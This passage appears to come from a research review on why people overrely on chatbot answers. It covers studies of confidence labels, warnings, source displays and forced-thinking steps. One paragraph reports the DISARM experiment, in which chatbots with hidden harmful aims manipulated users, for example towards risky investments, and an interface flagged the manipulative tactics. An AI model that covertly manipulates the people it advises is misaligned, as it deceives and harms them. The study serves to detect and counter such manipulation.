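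### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people who don't know an answer still decline to give one when a chatbot offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that are rarely described online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

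In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Those who could ask the model declined 6% and 3% of the time.

The third experiment also measured confidence. With no money at stake, access to the model raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. People rated their confidence even when they declined to answer, which pulled down the average for people without the model. But even if all those ratings had been zero, their average for the questions they did answer would have been only about 36.

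In the fourth experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Guessing was therefore better on average than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%, as under the similar rule for training models. The rule appeared on screen with every question.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
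|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the model raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from answers that would otherwise have been "I don't know", and the other 17 from answers that would otherwise have been right. Payment helped a little, as people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and gave more right answers. But at these rates, people with access to the model would lose an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

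In the fifth experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results were similar.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation, but participants had no way of knowing how often it was wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on more advanced models, the models were often right on all but the hardest ones, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments show how much harm that expectation can do when it is wrong, but not whether it is unreasonable in general.

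The results also don't show that fluency was responsible, because the researchers never varied the wording. They list three possible explanations: people trust AI, having an answer available makes it easier to commit to one, or fluent text suppresses the feeling of doubt. Giving some people the same wrong answers as single words instead of in full sentences would help separate the last explanation from the others.

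Feedback and payment together also only partly solve the problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and a chatbot that, unknown to them, was right on some and wrong on others. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when it led them into errors. One of the three experiments also paid people for accuracy and gave them feedback on each problem. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), this made them far more likely to override wrong advice, but Shaw and Nave report that a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

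### Doctors and other experts

Expertise could weaken these effects even without feedback, since an expert can compare an answer with what they already know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

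Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages appear to include the three cases where both groups received correct recommendations, so the loss on the flawed cases could have been about twice as large.

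The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but it had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the training helped, if at all. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the flawed recommendations left doctors worse off than working alone. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, calls the danger a "fluency trap" and notes that about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT. But the trial did not test the effect of fluency, because the researchers changed what the recommendations claimed and did not compare fluent errors with clumsily worded ones.

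A controlled study suggests that misleading text harms beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to correct, misleading or no AI explanations. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students who saw misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones.

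Experts can also follow bad advice that contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

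| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience roughly doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group erred more than half the time. The suggestions were bare categories, with no confident tone or explanation. Some of the effect people attribute to a chatbot's eloquence may therefore be ordinary deference to a machine. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases that deference.

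In Jones and colleagues' study, students who claimed more experience in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but were just as easy to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real specialists. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking tended to be more resistant, as Shaw and Nave also found, although Price and Stone's results suggested the opposite.

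Knowing the particular answer seems to matter more than knowing the field. When the researchers combined their experiments, the model was about 17 points better at persuading people of true answers than false ones if they were initially 90% sure of their own answer, but only about 1 point better if they were 50% sure. Most of the difference came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it. The same distinction may apply to the Radboud study's readers, who had passed a quiz on Tolkien. But confidence isn't a safe guide, since 45% of the answers students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

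### Doubt in everyday conversations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see when people question an answer but usually can't tell whether they were right to question it. In their chat records, Biswas and Lin distinguished *checking* replies, such as "What is your source?", from *challenging* replies, such as "The notice says Monday". A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified.

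An answer's wording was weakly related to what users did next. Hedged answers drew slightly more of both reactions. If 20 users checked an unhedged answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check a hedged answer for every 100 who accepted it. Hedges had a much larger effect in experiments, where researchers decided which answers contained them. In real chats, models may hedge more on difficult questions, and a doubtful user may look elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

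Answers that appealed to research, experts or another authority also drew more checks and challenges. Such language appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.3% included a written web address, so users who wanted to see the evidence often had to ask for it.

The task predicted users' reactions somewhat better than the wording did, though neither predicted them well. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% of the answers or more. This group included 14.0% of technical help conversations and 12.4% of requests for information, but only 5.2% of writing conversations. One plausible reason is that users get feedback when they try a technical fix. If their program still crashes, they don't need to judge the explanation by its tone.

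Users also challenged an answer 24.6 percentage points more often after challenging the previous one than after accepting it. Shuffling the order of replies within each conversation left 18.3 points of that gap, so most of it reflects conversations that were contentious throughout. Challenging one answer seems to do little to make a user warier of the next, which loosely fits the students who resisted false claims without becoming more sceptical of the adviser.

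Anthropic's *AI fluency index* (2026), which measures how skilfully people use Claude, compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a small program, with 8,621 other conversations. Users in the artifact conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask for the model's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. But people who ask for a program want different things from people who ask for facts, and they may have tested the program after leaving the chat.

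## Confidence labels, highlights and warnings

Users who rarely learn which answers were wrong could still benefit from a sign of reliability separate from the prose. A chatbot's interface might show a percentage beside the answer, highlight doubtful words in colour or display a warning under the text. Hedges within the answer serve a similar purpose, but the same model writes both the hedges and the claims.

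A confidence signal works only if answers with low scores are wrong more often than answers with high scores, and readers interpret the signal correctly. If it works, reliance on wrong answers should fall more than reliance on right ones, whereas an equal fall in both would mean only that readers had become warier of answers in general.

A change can pass this test without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones any better. In the table of ten answers, removing the polish would prevent more wrong acceptances than right ones, but it wouldn't improve the ranking. The gap between readers' ratings of right and wrong answers is therefore a stricter test.

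### Where the scores come from

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's pieces)

Suppose a model writes "1932" in two pieces, "193" with a probability of 0.99 and "2" with a probability of 0.40. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.37, because it averages the two pieces and the near-certain "193" partly offsets the doubtful "2". But the probability of the whole year is 0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.40, which would mean an uncertainty of 0.60.

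More fundamentally, these probabilities apply to words, not facts. A model may split its probability between "opened" and "was completed" even when the date is not in doubt, and it may give a very high probability to a popular misconception.

Comparing the meanings of repeated answers avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. The tests of whether hedges match a model's confidence use this method. But it requires many extra answers and misses any mistake that the model repeats every time.

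The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such estimates are often too high, even for wrong answers. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) describe an interface they built for ChatGPT that shows a confidence score out of 100. Half of the score came from ChatGPT's rating of its own answer, and the rest mostly from the number of suspected errors and working source links. On 128 test questions, the score averaged 83.80 for right answers and 82.44 for wrong ones, so it gave readers almost no help in telling them apart.

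Developers can improve a raw confidence signal by fitting it to answers already labelled right or wrong. For *U-Lens*, an interface that helps people check long answers, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on 7,059 passages of model-written text. A language model with web search had labelled each passage as supported or unsupported, and the program learned to estimate the chance of support from signals such as token probabilities. This method can correct scores that are merely too high, but it can't help if the signal is the same for right and wrong answers. The program may also learn the labelling model's mistakes.

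### What readers think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

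People who take "85%" to mean that an answer has already been checked have no reason to look further, whereas if they read it as a probability, they expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked its answers.

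In the experiment, each of 5,151 people studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates or how much of a blood-pressure drug to take. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five indicators:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
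- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence label rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label changed people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

The researchers attached high- and low-confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment can't show whether accurate labels would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures do allow a rough estimate, because the effects of the label and of correctness on ratings added together. If every right answer had been labelled high confidence and every wrong one low, the gap between their ratings would have doubled from about 0.15 points to 0.30. By the bell-curve estimate, the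 chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one would rise from about 55% to 59%. People might respond more strongly to labels that had proved accurate over time.

The type of indicator made little difference. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, initial trust was lowest with percentages and highest with plain labels, though the difference was small (*d* = 0.13).

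Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct, and the differences in trust between the indicators disappeared. People don't need an estimate of reliability once they know whether an answer is correct, so this is a weak objection to the indicators. But it suggests that a label won't do much to protect a chatbot's reputation after an error. Trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. On average, people who had seen high confidence lost more trust than those who had seen low confidence, though this could be partly because they started with more trust.

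### A bar, a diagram or marked words

A single score for a whole answer can hide a claim that is much less reliable than the rest. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people, nearly all graduates and none in medical jobs, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before answering.

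A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and another quarter saw a bar showing the model's estimate for the whole answer. The third group saw *relation-level* uncertainty, a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own estimate. The last group saw *token-level* uncertainty, with a darker red background behind words the model had given a lower probability.

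| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Diagram of the arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Marked words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Marking words raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers by about 6 points. Polish had the same effect on confidence in the table of ten answers. Participants' own accuracy was 64.8% with the marks and 65.7% with no display. The bar appears to have made participants worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the gap in agreement between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly across the four groups.

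Marking doubtful words makes people agree more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure readers about the unmarked words, which may look approved when only a few words are red. The study didn't test this explanation. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

By contrast, people who saw the diagram opened fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI, but they did not agree with it more often. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Both the diagram and the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers. That could be an improvement, because people with no display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong.

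Something other than the added detail may have caused these differences. The displays also looked different, and the bar and the diagram used the model's own estimates while the marks used token probabilities. The researchers deliberately kept answers with misleading scores, to reflect how current methods behave, so the displays may have failed because the scores were too poor for readers to use well.

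### Highlighting likely errors

Highlights can also mark statements that a program classifies as false, regardless of how probable their words are. After ChatGPT answered, the HILL interface sent a second request asking it to act as an independent fact-checker and find errors and subjective statements in the answer. HILL highlighted something in 24 of the 38 wrong answers, but also in 28 of the 90 right ones.

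These highlights were more informative than HILL's confidence score. Of the highlighted answers, 46% were wrong, compared with 18% of those without a highlight and about 30% of all answers. A reader who rejected every highlighted answer would discard more right answers than wrong ones, so the highlights are better used as a reason to check an answer.

Unmarked answers are a risk too. Seventeen survey participants rated HILL's validity at 6.00 out of 7 and ChatGPT's at 4.82, although ChatGPT wrote the answers in both. They were also less critical of statements presented as facts in HILL. Leiser and colleagues warn that this could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error, but they did not measure whether people acted on the answers.

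Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

U-Lens ranks the doubtful words, sentences and apparent contradictions in a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests a way to check it. Mei and colleagues had 18 regular users of language models review two answers as if preparing notes for a teammate, with up to five checks allowed per answer. The participants used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw only a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence. Both versions used the same scoring program.

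With the labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error. With U-Lens, they used 0.13 and finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. The same program produced the scores in both cases, so much of the gain probably came from marking narrower targets and ranking them. A label on a sentence with four facts doesn't show which fact to look up.

The U-Lens results are good evidence that highlights can direct effort, but weaker evidence that they improve judgement. People correctly judged 72.5% of the items they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% of those they checked with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures cover only the items people chose to check, so they don't show how many errors people missed elsewhere. One participant said that if U-Lens failed to mark an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

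### A general warning

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" contains no information about any particular answer, so it might lower belief in every answer or, once users get used to it, in none. Seven of the nine people who tried HILL's early designs saw no purpose in a pop-up disclaimer, and everyone already knew the information in it.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, nevertheless found that a warning had a selective effect. They had GPT-3.5 write a genuine answer to each question, and versions with a minor and a major hallucination. For a question about the sun's colour seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination pale violet and the major one neon green. Each of 419 people rated 18 answers, six of each kind, for accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning with every answer that responses "may contain inaccurate information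 about people, places, or facts".

| Answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers and left belief in the genuine ones unchanged. The gap in belief between genuine answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. This is the clearest case, among these experiments on displays and warnings, of people getting better at telling genuine answers from false ones.

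The warning was identical on every answer, so the improvement must have come from the readers. They may have read more carefully, or given more weight to doubts they already had. Either would help only if something in the answer seemed suspicious, and the researchers had planted suspicious details. For example, the neon-green answer called the sun's colour "a closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". A false dissertation title has no such clue, so a warning might help less with ordinary plausible errors.

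The effect was also small. Even with the warning, people rated minor hallucinations slightly above the middle of the scale. The warning led people to click "dislike" more often but had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared answers.

### Longer messages about risk

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller explanation works better than the usual disclaimer. In their preregistered experiment, 500 American adults read five prepared health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the disclaimer. The others first went through cards describing the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some people also read about how models produce text and why that leads to errors.

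The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how models worked had no clear additional effect. But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health questions (3.85) than people who saw only the disclaimer (3.97).

The cards reduced people's preference for language models over web search when they had medical questions or needed help living with a condition, but not when they wanted emotional companionship. The effect therefore depended somewhat on the task, but the experiment did not compare right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the cards helped people tell them apart. Lower trust could protect people from bad medical advice, put them off good advice, or do both.

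The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Nahar and colleagues had participants rate particular answers, so participants' existing knowledge could affect each rating. Zhou and colleagues asked people for their overall attitude after they had read a list of faults, and a general fall in trust is the natural response to such a list.

A much more specific warning can have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and described the aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of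 78%.

Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting all the advice would have produced the same result as recognising the bad parts. The warnings also relied on the chatbot's own record of the tactics it had chosen, which a real product would lack. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

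## Sources, counter-arguments and delays that prompt checking

A confidence label estimates how reliable an answer is, and readers can follow it without examining the answer's claims. Other designs are meant to make people examine those claims. Some place evidence beside each claim, some present a case against the answer, and some require a step before the user can see or accept the answer. Researchers call such a required step a *cognitive forcing function*. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or planned pause can prompt a doctor to reconsider an initial diagnosis.

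### One wrong answer under each design

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT to defend a false claim about Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees baseball team. It replied that Torre ranks third in major league history, with 2,326 wins as a manager. The number of wins is right, but he ranks fifth. If a chatbot gave the same reply to someone who had asked about Torre's record, any of these designs might expose the error.

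| Design | On the screen | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | "Torre ranks third, with 2,326 wins." | Nothing |
| Evidence beside each claim | The rank and the number of wins as separate claims, each next to a sentence from a source | Compare the sentences and notice "fifth" |
| Opposing case | The answer, next to an argument that Torre ranks fifth | Decide which argument is better, or look up the rank |
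| Own answer first | Only the question, until the user has entered a rank | Guess, then decide whether to change the guess |
| Delay | A "processing" message for 30 seconds | Wait, and perhaps think about the question |

A forced step, such as having to answer before seeing the chatbot's reply, gives users no new facts, so its value depends on what they already know. A baseball fan who had to answer first might remember that Torre was fifth and question the chatbot. Someone who knew nothing about baseball would guess at random, see a definite answer and probably switch to it. Evidence would give that person the missing fact. In terms of the two routes to persuasion, a forced step mainly increases users' motivation to think about the answer, while evidence increases their ability to do so.

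An opposing argument does some of both, but only if it is sound. When ChatGPT argued against the Torre claim, it gave the correct rank. But it argued absurdly against the true claim that one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It counted proposed missions as visits and said that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13.

### Passages and two-sided explanations

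In 2023, Si and colleagues compared several ways of helping people judge whether claims were true. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. They split the people into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, with no overall verdict, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

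The table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got them right or wrong, and it uses the same split for the groups that never saw that explanation.

| Material shown with the claim | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
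| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

Every claim was either true or false, so anyone who misjudged a claim that ChatGPT also got wrong had agreed with ChatGPT. By that measure, a two-sided explanation lowered agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, and with its right ones from 87% to 73%. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of false trust.

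The two-sided design therefore meets the standard of reducing wrong acceptances without an equal loss of right ones. It could still leave people with more mistakes, because right answers are more common. If the model judged 78 of 100 claims correctly, the design would prevent about five errors and cause about 11. At these rates, it would prevent as many errors as it caused if the model were right 60% of the time. For a more accurate model, showing an opposing case beside every answer makes sense only where believing a falsehood is much worse than rejecting a truth.

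Passages gave a better balance, reducing agreement with wrong verdicts by 19 points and with right ones by 8. Adding passages to the explanation did no harm when ChatGPT was right. The 8-point improvement when it was wrong was not statistically significant, although the paper's introduction calls it a significant reduction in overreliance. With 16 people in each group, the study can't establish which of these designs is best.

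The reasons people gave suggest why opposing arguments are an imperfect check. The most common approach, in 42% of the reasons, was to decide which side was more convincing. A reader who does that may be comparing two pieces of fluent prose, so surface cues can influence the result again. In another 27%, people noticed that both sides supported the same verdict, which happened when ChatGPT couldn't argue for the other one.

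### Matching claims to evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does some of the searching needed to check a chatbot's answer about scientific papers. It splits the answer into separate claims. When the user clicks on a claim, the interface highlights the matching claim from the papers, with the supporting text. It also lists in red any relevant claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't show.

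The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two drafts that a language model had written about Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler version that linked sentences to source text for the other. Their average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler version.

To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft survived:

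reliance = 1 − (word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text) / (words in the longer of the two)

The score was the share of the model's words that people kept, ignoring minor words such as "the". If someone replaced 50 of the 200 remaining words, the score would be 0.75. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the links, so although people trusted the model less, they kept about as much of its writing.

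Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour, but their measure can't show whether the behaviour was a mistake. An expert who checked every claim and found them all sound would leave the draft unchanged and score 1, as would someone who submitted it unread. To judge PaperTrail by the standard applied to the two-sided explanations, the researchers would have to count the errors people corrected and the sound passages they made worse.

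The conditions also discouraged editing. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned the lack of time. One doubted some of what the chatbot wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". People also found PaperTrail less usable than the links, and one described it as cluttered on a small laptop screen. A faster version might change what people do, but this experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

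In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had more success changing people's judgements. They showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. Workers chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 with explanations.

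However, the explanations nearly revealed which answer was better. Some of the weaker answers appeared beside a notice that the response "has no traceable origin". Every notice was accurate because the researchers had made the answers and knew their faults. Workers also made the second choice straight after the first, so they may have guessed that the new information was supposed to matter. Six of the 21 workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

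The result is good evidence that honest information about sources can overcome some of an answer's appeal. Even so, workers failed to prefer the better-supported answer 45% of the time. Some liked the other answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some saw no need for sources on matters of opinion. Support is also different from truth, since a model can recall a correct fact without a document to back it up.

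Displayed evidence can itself become a surface cue. *VArify* (2026), which presents a system for checking food science answers, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which experts overtrusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The diagrams may have had the same effect as the random citations that people trusted without opening.

### Personas and source clicks

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta ignored its links, even though the links were helpful. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether a chatbot's persona could change this.

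In the study, 57 people went through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health. A friendly version used emojis, humour and informal language, and a scientific version used statistics and technical terms. Both made the same claims, including one error, and each of the three replies had two links to accurate pages. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

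Two-thirds of them clicked no links. People with the friendly chatbot opened the source pages more often, counting repeat visits, but the persona by itself had no significant effect on how many different links they clicked, their accuracy, their agreement with the chatbot or their trust in it. Among people with low health literacy, who find health information harder to understand and use, the scientific persona drew more clicks instead. Degachi and colleagues suggest that these people may have clicked because they had trouble understanding the technical answers.

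Even the increase in page views is doubtful. Four people opened source pages more than 20 times each, while most opened none. The researchers used a statistical method suited to counts whose variance is close to their average. Here the average was 3.6 and the overall variance was about 58, so the method probably made the effect look more certain than it was. The low-literacy group also had only 17 people, divided between the two personas.

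In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, about half of the people who could check with a single click didn't do so. Designers who want everyone to check have to make some step compulsory.

### The first experiments on forced thinking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential test of such steps before ChatGPT existed. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

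Some people saw the suggestion at once, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, choose for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| Design | Correct on all pictures | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
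|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, a much smaller change. These designs therefore meet the standard, though people using them still did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

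People were somewhat less satisfied with the forcing designs. They rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5 with these designs and 2.64 without them. Their trust and willingness to use the system were slightly, but not significantly, lower with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. They describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. It could also mean that people liked the AI less because they noticed its errors.

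The benefit may be greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their accuracy on the whole task, including the choice of replacement, from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. But the two groups improved almost equally at identifying the ingredient, so the difference between them depends on which part of the task one measures.

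People can examine a picture of a meal while they wait, but a chatbot user who has asked about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to think about. The delay may even make the chatbot's answer seem more thoughtful, as a pause did in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

### Forced steps with language models

Tests with language models have been less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. They first answered alone, then saw a model's advice and answered again. The advice included a disclaimer, highlighted its uncertain parts, or left the answer implicit so that people had to work it out.

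These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve *appropriate* reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. In some cases, people grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a lighter obstacle. On certain topics, some of its 100 participants had to click twice instead of once to see a model's answer. They looked at fewer answers, and their accuracy stayed about the same. They also asked for less help on topics without the extra click, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the model was generally unreliable. If so, adding a click on topics where a model is weak could also discourage people from using it on topics it handles well.

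Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review a model's plan for each of five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting, along with a draft based on the plan. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both and a fourth did neither.

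People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered changes missed the most. The only significant difference was between these two groups, and neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. The paper concludes that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the result could mean that looking for assumptions helped, that considering changes did harm, or both.

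Two details further weaken the conclusion. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions exercise was associated with *less* accurate feedback than no exercise, although the simple averages show the opposite. They don't explain the conflict. They also assigned people to the four groups in rotation, yet 60 people finished without an exercise and only 45 finished with the assumptions exercise. If more of the impatient people dropped out of the assumptions group, those who remained would have been more careful from the start.

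Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce missed errors. One interviewee complained that thinking about changes "interrupted my thought process", but forcing functions are designed to cause roughly this kind of interruption.

### Who pays for friction

A forced step takes time on every answer but can prevent harm only on the wrong ones, so slowing down every reply becomes harder to justify as a chatbot gets more accurate. Suppose a 30-second wait lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, the average effect of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Over 100 answers, the user waits 50 minutes, which prevents four errors if the AI is right 75% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, the same wait prevents fewer than one error,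 and the user may also reject a few more right answers.

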